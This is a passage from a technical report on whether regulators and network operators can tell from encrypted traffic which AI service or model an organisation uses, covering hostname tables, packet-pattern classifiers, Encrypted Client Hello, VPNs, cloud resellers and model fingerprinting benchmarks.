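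The team compared a simple address table with two machine-learning classifiers: a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The table recorded which service had appeared most often at each address. The classifiers used the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets, along with totals for the flow, but not addresses or contents. The team built all three from the first week of traffic and tested them on the next three weeks.

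| Method | Correct service, week 2 | Correct service, week 4 | Correct provider, week 2 | Correct provider, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 87.3% | 76.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Neural network | 86.3% | 72.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Neural network without the first eight packets | 88.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Address table | 69.2% | 67.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

Machine learning was clearly better at naming the exact service. The address table was at least as good at naming the company behind it, and is far simpler. The company-level figures somewhat overstate accuracy because Google's services made up about 56% of the flows, so a method could score well largely by recognising Google.

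The classifiers lost about ten percentage points of accuracy or more within two weeks. Luxemburk and colleagues attributed this to a change in the certificate that Google's servers send. The certificate is encrypted, but its size affects the size of the early packets, and the neural network relied heavily on the fifth packet. Google had added two domains to the certificate, which made it larger, and the network's average recall for Google services fell from about 92% to 67% during the second week. This explanation is an inference, since the dataset does not contain the certificates, but it fits the finding that classifiers trained without the first eight packets lost much less accuracy. The size of Google's certificate changed eight times in the following four months, so a regulator using such a classifier would have to keep retesting it.

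The address table found more than 99% of the flows for 58 services and hardly got worse during the test, but it found less than 10% for 24 others, mostly because they shared addresses with other services. Three services, all on Cloudflare's content-delivery network, moved to entirely new addresses during the test, and the table's recall for them fell to about zero. The machine-learning classifiers kept working about as well as before for two of those three, which is a good argument for using both methods together.

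The recordings ended on 27 November 2022, three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any lesson for AI services is indirect. An address is probably strong evidence of contact with a provider that has its own address range and few products, such as Anthropic with its API. For Google or Microsoft, the address may identify the company but not show whether the user was talking to a chatbot, reading email or searching the web. Like the phone study, this one was limited by being a closed-world test, as Luxemburk and colleagues acknowledge.

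### Chatbot apps and API endpoints

Most of this evidence concerns people using chatbots. Montieri and colleagues studied phone apps, Kitsul studied ChatGPT in a browser, and Hu and colleagues took their hostnames from apps. When an organisation builds AI into its own software, that software contacts an API endpoint, often from a server and with no person present. This traffic is simpler and goes to different hostnames.

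The best evidence on API endpoints comes from Canale and Soulis, who tested their detector on 12 artificial agents, most of them connected to real providers. It found all 12 in at least three of five runs and raised no false alarms on nine harmless programs. However, the detector ran on the same computer as the agents and could see what each program was doing. From the connection alone, it could identify only Anthropic with confidence, which has a dedicated address range. OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and the aggregator OpenRouter were behind shared content-delivery networks, and the detector detected agents using these services only because they were also running commands on the computer.

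The detector also depended on Windows' temporary store of DNS answers, which kept the providers' names for only one to five minutes. It missed the agent using OpenAI's API in two of the five runs because OpenAI's DNS answers last at most 60 seconds and had expired before the first scan began. An internet provider or gateway would not have this problem, because it can log a DNS lookup, or a server name in a handshake, as it happens.

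There is little evidence on whether packet patterns alone could identify an API provider. Nguyen and colleagues recorded traffic from ChatGPT and Claude through their APIs, ChatGPT in a browser, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They wanted to simulate the traffic and did not test whether a classifier could tell the services apart. Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint, a classifier that recognised the agent behind a traffic recording with an F1 of 0.866. But many agents let the user change provider with a single setting, so identifying the agent may not identify the service.

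Operators can sometimes estimate the mix of uses from traffic totals. Madory found more flows per customer address for Claude than for ChatGPT, which he considers consistent with more use by developers and through the API. That may be true of the whole population, but the flow count would be weak evidence about any one company.

Regulators benefit from recording whether a connection goes to a chatbot app or an API, because API connections are more likely to be for work. They usually come from software that somebody set up, whereas an employee may visit a chatbot's website to ask a private question. However, a developer's weekend experiment with an API would look the same as work use.

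### When a hostname settles the matter

A visible hostname can reliably identify the service a device contacted if three conditions hold. The name must belong only to that service, which is true of `copilot.microsoft.com` but not of Google's main domain. The observer must have read the name from the connection or matched the connection to the right DNS lookup. The client must not have hidden or falsified the name, or gone through a reseller. If all three hold, a classifier that guesses the service from packet patterns adds nothing. If the name is missing, a dedicated IP address can identify the service almost as reliably, but a classifier's guess is at most a reason to look further.

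Contact with an AI service doesn't prove that anyone used it. An app may connect to its provider when someone opens it, even if they type nothing. The artificial agents of Canale and Soulis contacted real AI providers every few seconds with an invalid account key, so the providers refused every request and no model answered. A log of only names and times would show a computer constantly contacting an AI company. Byte counts would help, since a refusal is much smaller than a long answer.

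The methods that identify the service also don't do well at showing what it was used for. Montieri and colleagues tested whether their network could tell if each connection came from a text session or an image session, which is about the simplest distinction of purpose. Even with the server names visible, F1 for identifying both the app and the session type was only 49.9%. The network labelled 44.5% of the connections from ChatGPT's image sessions correctly and mislabelled another 44.5% as text. Ranking CVs and reformatting them both involve only text, so telling those uses apart would be even harder.

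## When is the service's name hidden or misleading?

An organisation can use Anthropic's model Claude every day without contacting a hostname that mentions Claude or Anthropic. This is usually because it buys access from a cloud company, a reseller or a software vendor, so its computers contact that company instead. Newer encryption can also hide the hostname.

### Models rented from a cloud company

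Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other developers' models alongside their own. Amazon's service, Bedrock, has regional hostnames, such as `bedrock-runtime.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com` for Frankfurt. A program specifies the model in the part of the web address after the hostname, and TLS encrypts that part. The hostname therefore shows that a program contacted a hosted AI service, but not which model it used. Requests to Claude and to one of DeepSeek's open-weight models can go to the same hostname, so an agency that bans DeepSeek's models could not enforce the ban by observing these connections.

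Google's Vertex AI uses hostnames such as `europe-west1-aiplatform.googleapis.com`. These are weaker evidence, because companies also use Vertex AI to train and run their own forecasting models, such as one that predicts a supermarket's milk sales.

Microsoft's Azure customers can choose the first part of their hostname. A firm called Contoso might use `contoso.openai.azure.com`, which reveals both the firm's name and the service. The `openai.azure.com` ending can mislead, because Microsoft also lets customers use such addresses to call models from other developers, including DeepSeek.

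Cloud companies also sell private links, which connect a customer's rented servers to the AI service inside the cloud company's network. If the program using the service runs on one of those servers, its requests never cross the public internet, and neither the office gateway nor the office's internet provider can record them. A program in the office can reach the same link through a leased line or an encrypted tunnel to the cloud. An observer then sees the tunnel but can't tell AI requests from the backups and database queries that share it. The organisation's own DNS server may still log the lookup of the service's name, because a private link can keep the ordinary hostname and translate it to a private address.

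### One model, three routes

Suppose the contract-summarising program uses Claude, and the company that runs it is choosing between three suppliers.

| Supplier | Hostname an observer can read | Where the request names Claude | What the hostname establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `api.anthropic.com` | Encrypted body of the request | Contact with Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock, Frankfurt | `bedrock-runtime.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com` | Encrypted path after the hostname | Contact with Bedrock, developer unknown |
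| OpenRouter | `openrouter.ai` | Encrypted body of the request | Contact with a reseller, developer unknown |

The contracts and the model are the same in all three cases, but only the first hostname identifies the developer. A regulator whose list of hostnames includes cloud platforms and resellers could tell in every case that the company uses hosted AI, but could tell that it uses Claude only in the first.

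The company could also switch suppliers of Claude for ordinary reasons, such as a discount on its cloud bill. Its connections to Anthropic would then stop, and a regulator that counts them might wrongly conclude that the company no longer used Claude.

### Software with AI built in

Many organisations use AI through software they bought for another purpose. Suppose a law firm's document system has a button that summarises a file. When a lawyer presses it, the browser contacts the software vendor, and the vendor's server contacts the AI company. The firm's internet provider sees only the first connection, which goes to the same hostname the browser uses to open or save a document. The second connection starts at the vendor's server and carries requests from all the vendor's customers.

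Adding the vendor to the list of AI hostnames would not solve this, because it would flag every firm that stores documents with the vendor, including those that have never pressed the button. Text arriving in small bursts is not a reliable sign of AI use either, because a person typing in a shared document can also produce small, frequent packets.

*Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the server name can differ from the service a device actually reaches, particularly in traffic between machines that use APIs. Network operators therefore already check the name against DNS records, the server's certificate and the reputation of the IP address.

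### How Encrypted Client Hello works

In the cases so far, the observer can at least read a hostname. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the TLS extension standardised in March 2026, hides the real one. The standard, by Rescorla and colleagues, splits the client's opening message into two:

1. The company that runs the web servers creates an encryption key. Each participating website publishes that key in DNS, normally in an "HTTPS record", a newer type of entry that tells browsers how to connect.
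2. The browser fetches the record and writes an inner ClientHello, which contains the real hostname.
3. The browser encrypts the inner message with the key and places it inside an outer ClientHello. The outer message also has a server name, but it is a general one that many websites share.
4. The server decrypts the inner message and continues the connection with it. If it can't, perhaps because the key is out of date, it answers under the shared name and can supply a new key. The browser then drops the connection before sending any data and tries again.

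According to Cloudflare's *ECH Protocol*, all ECH-enabled websites on Cloudflare share the name `cloudflare-ech.com`. An observer can see that someone is visiting a website on Cloudflare but not which one.

The length of the encrypted part could still reveal the hostname, so the standard recommends padding. If the real name has D characters and the longest name on the server has M, the browser adds M − D bytes, then rounds the whole message up to a multiple of 32 bytes. If M is 30, for example, `claude.ai` (9 characters) gets 21 extra bytes and `chatgpt.com` (11 characters) gets 19, so both take up 30 bytes before rounding.

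A browser that has no ECH key for a website should send a decoy, a block of random bytes in the same format as a real ECH field. Otherwise ECH connections would stand out, and a firewall could block them without affecting much other traffic. When a browser sends a decoy, the real hostname stays readable elsewhere in the same message, so an ECH field alone doesn't show that the name is hidden.

Even with ECH, an observer can see the destination's IP address, and can also see the hostname if the DNS lookup was unencrypted. ECH therefore hides the service only if the browser also uses encrypted DNS and the service shares its IP address with other websites.

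The shared name can also be false. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* reports `google.com` as the visible name for eight ECH configurations on Amazon's servers in Tokyo and three at the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki. A monitor relying on the server name alone would have logged those connections as Google. Checking the IP address would have revealed the mismatch.

### How much traffic hides its name

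Hajda and colleagues looked up 13,428,012 domains on 19 February 2025 and found ECH keys for 1,106,666 of them, or 8.2%. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. It turned ECH on by default for free-plan customers in August and September 2024, and lets customers on other plans choose whether to use it. The hosting company Vercel has since started offering ECH under its own shared name, `vercel-ech.com`, at first for a limited set of domains in the United States.

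In the researchers' data from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a median of 21.46% of Firefox clients used ECH at least once a day between April and September 2025. A single visit to a small website on Cloudflare is enough for a client to be counted. Firefox made roughly 180 million real ECH handshakes a day over TCP, the older of the two main transport protocols, and more than 60 billion with a decoy ECH field, so only about 0.3% of the handshakes with an ECH field hid a name.

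*Encrypted Client Hello Is Coming* (Merlach, Trevisan and Giordano, 2025) found a similar gap at an Italian university campus with about 35,000 students. Of the 106 million QUIC connections recorded there in February 2025, 59% carried an ECH field. Cloudflare was the only company whose servers supported ECH, and even among connections to Cloudflare, only 1.96% contained a real encrypted name. One reason is that few websites had published a key. Only 16% of Cloudflare's answers to HTTPS record lookups contained one.

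The university could log which hostnames its computers looked up, even when the handshake that followed was encrypted, because it configures them to use its own DNS server. A monitor outside that server could not have linked the lookups to individual users.

These measurements are from 2025, before the standard was final, and adoption has probably grown since. Most of the growth depends on a few hosting companies, so adoption could jump suddenly. Cloudflare's default setting alone put more than a million domains behind one name within weeks.

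### Leaks from protected websites

Loading a website that uses ECH can still expose its name. Hajda and colleagues opened 150,778 ECH-enabled websites in an automated Firefox browser and checked whether each request used both ECH and encrypted DNS. The first connection hid the name on 97.28% of the websites, but on 8.9%, at least one request to the same registered domain exposed it while the page was loading.

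The researchers found 6,505 cases that looked like gaps in a website's configuration. In 5,207 of them, the main domain used ECH but a subdomain consistently did not. These subdomains were most often `www`, `cdn` (which typically delivers images and scripts) and `api`. If an AI company made the same mistake, protecting the page where people chat but not the server that delivers the page's images, an observer could still read the company's domain.

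If we also count requests to other companies, such as advertisers and analytics services, 99.74% of pages exposed at least one hostname. These companies' hostnames don't directly identify the website, but the combination might, since few websites use exactly the same set of services. Hajda and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Whether AI services use ECH

ChatGPT's website apparently does not publish the key needed to hide its name with Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). defo.ie, the test site of a project that develops ECH for the encryption library OpenSSL, publishes a log of the domains its visitors check. On 13 November 2026, `chatgpt.com` had an HTTPS record without an ECH key. The next day, `google.com` had no key either. Each result covers one hostname at one moment, and related hostnames can differ, so the `google.com` result doesn't show whether `gemini.google.com`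 has a key. None of the 50 most recent checks in the log was of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or a model provider's API endpoint.

OpenAI could probably turn on ECH for ChatGPT quickly, since the addresses in ChatGPT's DNS record belong to Cloudflare. Observers would then see `cloudflare-ech.com`, a name that more than a million other domains share. The IP address might still identify ChatGPT, depending on which other websites use it.

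Anthropic would gain much less from ECH because its website, like its API, uses the company's own addresses. IPinfo's *Autonomous System details* lists a block of 512 IPv4 addresses under the company's name. In March 2026, `anthropic.com`, `claude.ai` and `code.claude.com` all led to a single address in that block, according to URLert's *160.79.104.10* (2026). Netify, a traffic-identification company, labels the address as dedicated to Claude in its own *160.79.104.10*. An observer who could no longer read the hostname would still know that the connection went to Anthropic. But they couldn't tell from the address whether the person was talking to Claude or reading a press release on the company's website, as they can from the hostname today.

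Software that calls an API may adopt ECH later than browsers do. Chrome, Edge and Firefox already support it, but Hajda and colleagues report that OpenSSL, which most Python programs use for encryption, did not as of early 2026. A company's contract program may therefore keep sending a readable hostname for some time while its employees' browsers hide theirs.

### Identifying a service without its name

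Without the hostname, an observer must rely on the address and the packet pattern. The classifier that Montieri and colleagues tested did much worse once they masked the server names. Researchers at Allot, an Israeli company that sells traffic-inspection equipment, report much better results on a far larger set of applications.

Kahana, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-enabled Applications*, recorded traffic on a large mobile network in September 2024. About 52% of connections went to a server address where a single application accounted for at least 95% of the traffic. An observer could identify the application behind those connections from the address alone and would seldom be wrong. The share drops to about 10% if only addresses that served exactly one application are counted, as the team reports in a later paper.

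*Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-Enabled Applications*, the later paper by Kahana, Stein and Glickman, describes a system that classifies traffic in stages. If one application dominates an address, the system labels the traffic as that application. If several applications share a popular address, it uses a separate classifier trained for the company that owns the network, such as Google or Amazon. A general classifier handles the rest. The classifiers use the sizes, directions and times of up to 50 packets from the first second of a connection, but not the server name.

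The team trained the system on four days of traffic and tested it on later recordings from the same network. The table compares the staged version with a single classifier that had no access to the server's address.

| Method | F1 after one week | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet patterns without the server's address | 90.0% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Staged system with the server's address | 94.7% | 92.9% | 90.9% |

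The address helped more as time passed, because the packet patterns went out of date faster than the address did. Accuracy for Google's applications fell significantly within a month, and for Facebook's and Amazon's mainly in the second month. Luxemburk and colleagues saw a similar decline on the Czech research network. Kahana and colleagues suggest that an operator could limit the loss of accuracy by retraining only the groups whose accuracy had dropped.

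These scores give a regulator limited evidence of how well the system identifies a particular AI service. The researchers do not report a separate score for any AI service, and the overall scores are averages weighted by traffic. The most common applications on the network were Google's background services (14.6% of connections) and TikTok (10.6%). If a chatbot made up 0.1% of connections and the system mislabelled every one, the overall score would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also put every application below 0.05% of connections into a single class called "Other", so a little-used AI service would have no label of its own.

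The team used labels from Allot's own inspection system as the correct answers. It removed the connections that the system could not fully identify, about 10% of the recordings, and these may well have been the hardest cases. Allot also has a commercial interest in showing that inspection still works under ECH. The test on later traffic is a strength, but the method has been tried on only one mobile network, and an office network carries a different mix of applications.

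The address also doesn't show which model an organisation uses when it reaches the model through a cloud platform or a reseller. Even if the staged system correctly identified a connection as Bedrock, it would not show whether Claude or another model produced the answer.

### How network operators can respond

An organisation can often recover the hostname on its own network by turning off ECH in the browsers it manages or decrypting the traffic at its gateway. Cloudflare also describes a method in which the network's DNS server withholds the ECH key, so the browser sends an ordinary ClientHello with a readable hostname. An internet provider could do the same to subscribers who use its DNS server. Websites could make this tampering detectable by signing their DNS records, but only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records that Hajda and colleagues found were signed.

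Campling and colleagues list gaps in these measures. The measures don't cover visitors' phones or employees' own laptops, and some programs may support ECH without offering a way to turn it off. Small firms may lack the money or staff to manage every device. A regulator that relies on an organisation's gateway logs could therefore get readable names from office computers but only `cloudflare-ech.com` from personal phones on the same network.

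The July 2026 draft by Campling and colleagues is the fullest recent statement of the operators' objections to ECH. It is an individual submission, not an agreed internet standard, and two of its five authors are from Broadcom, which sells network-security products. Campling and colleagues accept that ECH improves privacy and do not oppose the standard itself. Their main complaint is that it removes information that schools, companies and internet providers use to meet legal duties. Some schools must filter harmful websites, and many countries require internet providers to block listed domains. Campling and colleagues also object that browser makers can turn ECH on without the user or the device's owner knowing, whereas people usually choose to use a virtual private network.

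They also warn that a company may start to decrypt traffic it previously left alone, because its gateway can no longer use the hostname to exempt private browsing. They add that a provider that can't read hostnames may block whole IP addresses, which cuts off unrelated websites at the same address. Russia already does something similar by blocking connections that show Cloudflare's shared name, according to research that Hajda and colleagues cite.

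The second warning matters more for monitoring AI use. A gateway that reads hostnames can record that an employee contacted ChatGPT without seeing the conversation. If ECH leads the company to decrypt the connection instead, the company can also read what the employee typed.

Campling and colleagues also give a less convincing example from wholesale finance, where firms may have to keep complete records of communications to reduce the risk of insider trading. They argue that ECH, which encrypts the server name, can leave the audit trail incomplete. But a server name doesn't show what a trader told a chatbot, so a firm that needs that record has to keep the text whether or not the name is encrypted.

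Operators could read the server's certificate under TLS 1.2, and when TLS 1.3 encrypted it, they switched to reading the server name. No other field in the handshake identifies the website as directly, so when the server name is encrypted too, they will have to rely more on IP addresses, DNS and software on the devices.

### VPNs and shared relays

A VPN hides more than ECH does. It encrypts all the traffic it carries from a device and sends it to the VPN's server, which forwards it to the real destinations. An observer between the device and that server can see the server's address and the amount and timing of the traffic, but not the AI service's addresses or hostnames. The device's DNS lookups are also hidden if the VPN handles them. The observer therefore can't identify the AI service by matching the VPN traffic against a list of AI hostnames or addresses.

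The tunnel also mixes connections, so if an employee talks to a chatbot while a file uploads and a video call runs, the observer sees one combined stream. The tunnel changes packet sizes and times less than one might expect, which Kahana and colleagues note is true of methods that conceal metadata in general. Some researchers have tried to use packet sizes and times to identify the model behind a VPN connection.

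Shared relays have a similar effect. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, for example, sends a user's web browsing through two servers run by different companies. The first server passes on the traffic without the user's address, and only the second can read which website the user is visiting. The user's internet provider can see only a connection to the first server. The website receives an address that the user shares with many other people, so a regulator who obtained the AI service's connection logs could not tell from the address which organisation the user belonged to.

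Using a VPN is poor evidence that somebody is hiding something. Companies require VPNs for remote work, so a regulator that treated every VPN connection as suspicious would flag most firms whose staff work from home. Russia has tried to recognise VPN traffic automatically, but recognising a VPN doesn't reveal which services people reach through it.

A company VPN may only change where the traffic is visible. When an employee at home connects through the office, the home internet provider sees only the company's VPN server. If the company routes all traffic through the office and the employee opens ChatGPT, the office gateway can record the hostname as if the employee were at a desk there. With a commercial VPN, the traffic leaves from the VPN company's server instead, mixed with other customers' traffic. In both cases, the AI provider still knows which account sent the request, because the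 customer has to log in or supply a key.

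## Can traffic show which model produced the answer?

A request names the model only in its encrypted part, so an observer who knows which company answered must still infer the model from the sizes and times of the packets that carry the answer. In the laboratory, one classifier picked the right model out of ten 97.7% of the time, but the conditions were much easier than those a regulator would face.

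### Why a model leaves a trace

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token requires a calculation that takes account of all the text so far, and the time this takes depends on the model's size and design and on the hardware. If tᵢ is the moment at which the model generates token i, the inter-token time is

Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

When a service streams its answers, the pace of generation carries over to the packets. A packet that leaves at tᵢ arrives at tᵢ + l + εᵢ. Here l is the usual delay on the route, and εᵢ is the jitter, the part of the delay that varies from packet to packet. If every packet held exactly one token, the observer would measure intervals of

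Δtᵢ + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The usual network delay cancels out when measuring the gaps between packets, so distance alone doesn't hide how fast a model generates tokens. Jitter, which is variation in that delay, and packing several tokens into one packet both obscure the speed.

Packet sizes are a second clue. Models differ in how they word answers and split text into tokens, so two models that answer the same question send pieces of different lengths.

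Some classifiers group packets into bursts. A burst is an unbroken run of data-carrying packets in one direction. If the client sends two packets, the server replies with five and the client sends one more, that makes three bursts. The size of a burst is its total number of bytes, and its duration is the time from its first packet to its last. (Nguyen and colleagues use the word differently, for packets that arrive close together in time.)

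### Sixteen small models and ten commercial ones

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues tested whether the time between tokens can identify a model in *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025). They wanted customers to be able to check that a reseller supplies the model it advertises. They began with 16 open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, all running on the same graphics card. The table gives the average time between tokens for four of them.

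| Model | Between tokens, same computer | Between packets, local network | Between packets, internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 2.9 ms | 3.2 ms | 57 ms |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 4.2 ms | 5.0 ms | 84 ms |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 7.0 ms | 7.3 ms | 124 ms |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 9.9 ms | 10.3 ms | 176 ms |

On a single computer, the intervals between tokens were steady and generally longer for larger models. But they also depended on which processor ran the model. The same models took roughly ten times as long per token on the computer's main processor as on its graphics card.

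In the internet test, with the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average intervals grew 13- to 21-fold. The models can hardly have slowed down that much, so most of the increase probably comes from packets that each carried a dozen tokens or more. The models' averages stayed in roughly the same order, but individual intervals varied widely, with standard deviations of 100 to 306 milliseconds. Alhazbi and colleagues concluded that simple timing comparisons are probably impractical over the internet.

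They therefore trained a neural network. Given raw packet sizes and intervals, it memorised the training data and did poorly on new samples. It did much better with 36 statistics computed over half-second stretches of traffic, such as the highest packet rate, the regularity of the intervals and the correlation between packet size and timing. With these, F1 was above 0.85 for most of the small models, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 for closely related ones, such as the versions of Microsoft's Phi.

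The test that matters more to a regulator covered ten commercial models: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and four from the French company Mistral. The team used the models through their websites, not an API. The team trained the network on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it on new recordings.

| Test recordings | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Another day | 85% |
| Another network (trained in Qatar, tested in Sweden) | 74% |
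| Through a VPN server in Germany | 71% |

The VPN result is the most striking because the pace of the answer was still partly visible through a tunnel that hides the hostname and address. However, the researchers do not describe any other traffic in the tunnel, and an office VPN would usually carry a lot of it.

The scores also mix two tasks, recognising the company and recognising the model. Each company's website packs and delivers text differently, which may help a classifier tell OpenAI from Mistral without detecting any difference between their models. Many of the errors confused models from the same company, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or Mistral's Large 2 and Nemo. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, who can usually identify the company from the hostname and needs the classifier only to tell that company's models apart.

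The test data was also more limited than it appears. The network classified overlapping samples, each covering about 13 seconds of traffic according to the published settings, so a 1,000-second test contains only about 75 non-overlapping samples.

### A larger test on open-weight models

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published in September 2026, used far more data. The researchers put 60 questions to each of ten open-weight models 100 times, producing 60,000 recordings. The questions included requests for summaries, code and solutions to logic puzzles. The researchers used a random forest classifier, which combines many decision trees, and always tested it on questions absent from its training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average recall across the ten models, was 97.7%.

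To find out which traffic statistics mattered, the team tested each group alone and then left out each group in turn. This version of the test used one recording for each combination of model and question, and it reached 95.7% with all the statistics.

| Group of statistics | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 87.8% | 95.8% |
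| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Packet and byte rates | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Timing data wasn't needed to identify the model. Burst statistics alone worked almost as well as all the statistics together, mainly because of the bursts' byte counts. Telling ten equally likely models apart takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. The researchers estimated that the byte counts of the response bursts supplied 3.02 bits and the intervals between response packets supplied 1.68.

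Some of this information may come from the server software rather than the models. The smallest burst in a response was almost constant for any one model but took eight different values across the ten models. A burst whose size does not depend on the question is unlikely to contain the model's own words. The researchers suggest several explanations, including metadata that the server sends with the answer.

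The classifier may have relied partly on the length of the model's name, which many model servers repeat in every streamed message. A longer name would make each packet larger. The names of the ten models, as the benchmark lists them, also have exactly eight different lengths. The classifier most often confused Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, whose names both have 20 characters. This could be a coincidence, and the server may have used other names. But if the classifier did rely on name length, it could fail on the same model under another name.

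The researchers interpret the trace as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system. Two of the models, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, share the same architecture, yet the classifier recognised them with 100% and 96.7% recall, respectively. The researchers attribute this to the second model's extra scientific training, which changes how it answers. That is plausible, but the two models' names also differ in length.

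### More candidates and different wording

The classifier's accuracy fell as the list of possible models grew, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with twenty. With a simpler set of 35 statistics, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. An aggregator offers hundreds of models, and nobody knows how much further accuracy would fall with a list that long.

Changes in how people used the models reduced accuracy more. When the researchers added instructions before and after each question without changing the request itself, accuracy fell from 93.2%, the baseline in this version of the test, to 69.5%. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Accuracy was 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5.

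The benchmark treats these changes as possible defences, but developers also make them for ordinary reasons. The contract-summarising program probably adds standing instructions to each contract, and its developer may have lowered the temperature to get more consistent summaries. A classifier trained on plain questions could do much worse on such a program, even if the developer isn't trying to hide the model.

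### What a regulator would not know

The benchmark gave its classifier several advantages that a regulator would lack:

- The models had about 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server, where they also recorded the packets. The recordings therefore contain none of the internet jitter that blurred the models' timing between Qatar and Sweden.
- It was a closed-world test, in which every recording came from a model on the list.
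- The researchers knew when each exchange began and ended. On an office network, an observer has to work this out, often while a browser has several connections open.

A regulator could shorten the list of candidates by first identifying the service. If an office contacts Anthropic's API, the candidates are the models that Anthropic publicly lists for it. The regulator could open its own account, put varied questions to each model and record the answers for comparison. Combining the results from thousands of the office's requests would average out random errors, but it would not correct a consistent confusion between two models. The commercial test suggests that models from the same company are the most likely to be confused.

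No open-world test of packet-based model identification on commercial APIs appears to have been published in 2026 or earlier. Nguyen and colleagues recorded API traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model Qwen in 2026, but for text they used only one model from each provider, so their recordings can't show whether a difference in traffic comes from the model or from the provider's servers.

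The nearest open-world test, in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), identified agents rather than models. Its classifier, AgentPrint, scored an F1 of 0.866 in a closed-world test on 50 agents, and the median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added traffic from agents it had never seen. This doesn't settle whether traffic can show which model an agent uses. AgentPrint recognises an agent by how it works through a task, such as a web search followed by a written summary, and many customised versions of ChatGPT can work differently while using the same model. The researchers also assumed that the user contacts only one agent at a time and that the observer can separate this traffic from other browsing.

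A regulator can't assume that a classifier with a high closed-world score would notice when an office used a model missing from its list. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study in a related field, identifies AI agents by what they do on web pages, not by their packets. Its method identified Seed-2-lite with an F1 of 96.1% in the closed-world test. But when Seed-2-lite was left out of the training data, the method was worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar on three of four datasets. GPT-5.4 had a lower closed-world score but was much easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

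### When the trace changes but the model does not

Commercial providers run the same model in different ways. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that an open-weight model offered through an API is a different service at each host, and one that changes over time. Their description of a service includes the model variant, the protocol's behaviour, the delays and the speed, all of which can affect the packets. A fingerprint of a Llama model recorded at one cloud company may therefore not match the same model at another.

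Hardware also affects the fingerprint, as Alhazbi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest recalibrating whenever the hardware changes, which they expect to happen infrequently. That may work for someone who runs the server, but an outside observer usually doesn't know when a provider has moved a model to newer chips. A large provider may also run one model on several kinds of chip at once.

Batching also affects the pace. Providers process requests from many customers together to use their chips efficiently, so the time per token can depend on how busy the service is. The test on another day included some of this variation and still reached an F1 of 85%, so part of the fingerprint persisted. But the test did not compare different months or software versions.

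Turning on speculative decoding changes packet timing and size, even though the model's parameters stay the same. A quick method first guesses the next few tokens, and the main model then checks them all in one step. The server can send several tokens together if several guesses are right, but sends only one if the first guess is wrong.

The resulting pattern also depends heavily on the text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes a test with 50 medical questions, each asked twice. The researchers compared the number of tokens produced at each step and scored the similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. Two answers to the same question scored 0.9 to 1, while answers to different questions scored 0.4 to 0.8. Because one model can produce such different traces, a classifier needs examples from many kinds of questions to learn what is typical of the model.

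These techniques are already in commercial use. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that DeepSeek has deployed multi-token prediction, a related method that produces several tokens at a time, and that API connections pack varying numbers of tokens into each encrypted packet. Some chatbot providers also pad their messages for privacy, which hides the length of each piece of text.

Model updates are the last source of drift. Alhazbi and colleagues trained their network on traffic from models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By mid-2026, Nguyen and colleagues were recording traffic from ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A regulator would have to collect new fingerprints after each release, and might also have to after a provider made unannounced changes to its servers. The Czech study of ordinary web traffic showed that even a small server change can quickly make a classifier less accurate.

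Some evidence suggests that fingerprints are stable over shorter periods. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their trials with the same model, the distributions of packet sizes and intervals overlapped. The main intervals between bursts were also consistent across Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G, so a fingerprint recorded on a wired office connection might still be useful on a mobile one.

### Answers that arrive all at once

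These methods work best when the service streams its answer. Streaming lets a chatbot user start reading at once. The contract program may have no one waiting to read its output, so its developer can set the API to return the whole summary when it is finished.

When a provider doesn't stream its answer, the observer sees an upload, a wait and a download, but no packets that show how fast the model generated the text. Nguyen and colleagues found that packet sizes and intervals were then similar across providers, and that the text arrived at an almost constant rate, much like a file. Providers differed only slightly even when they streamed their answers.

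The remaining clues are the length of the wait and the size of the answer. An observer could divide the size by the wait to estimate the model's speed, but the wait also includes time spent in a queue and the time the model took to process the contract. Size alone is unreliable, since in the September benchmark the total volume of the response identified the right model only 23% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

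Regulators may therefore find it hardest to identify the model behind a company's own software, which is the use most likely to be for work. The commercial test by Alhazbi and colleagues does not cover this case because it used websites that stream their answers.

### Agents and simultaneous requests

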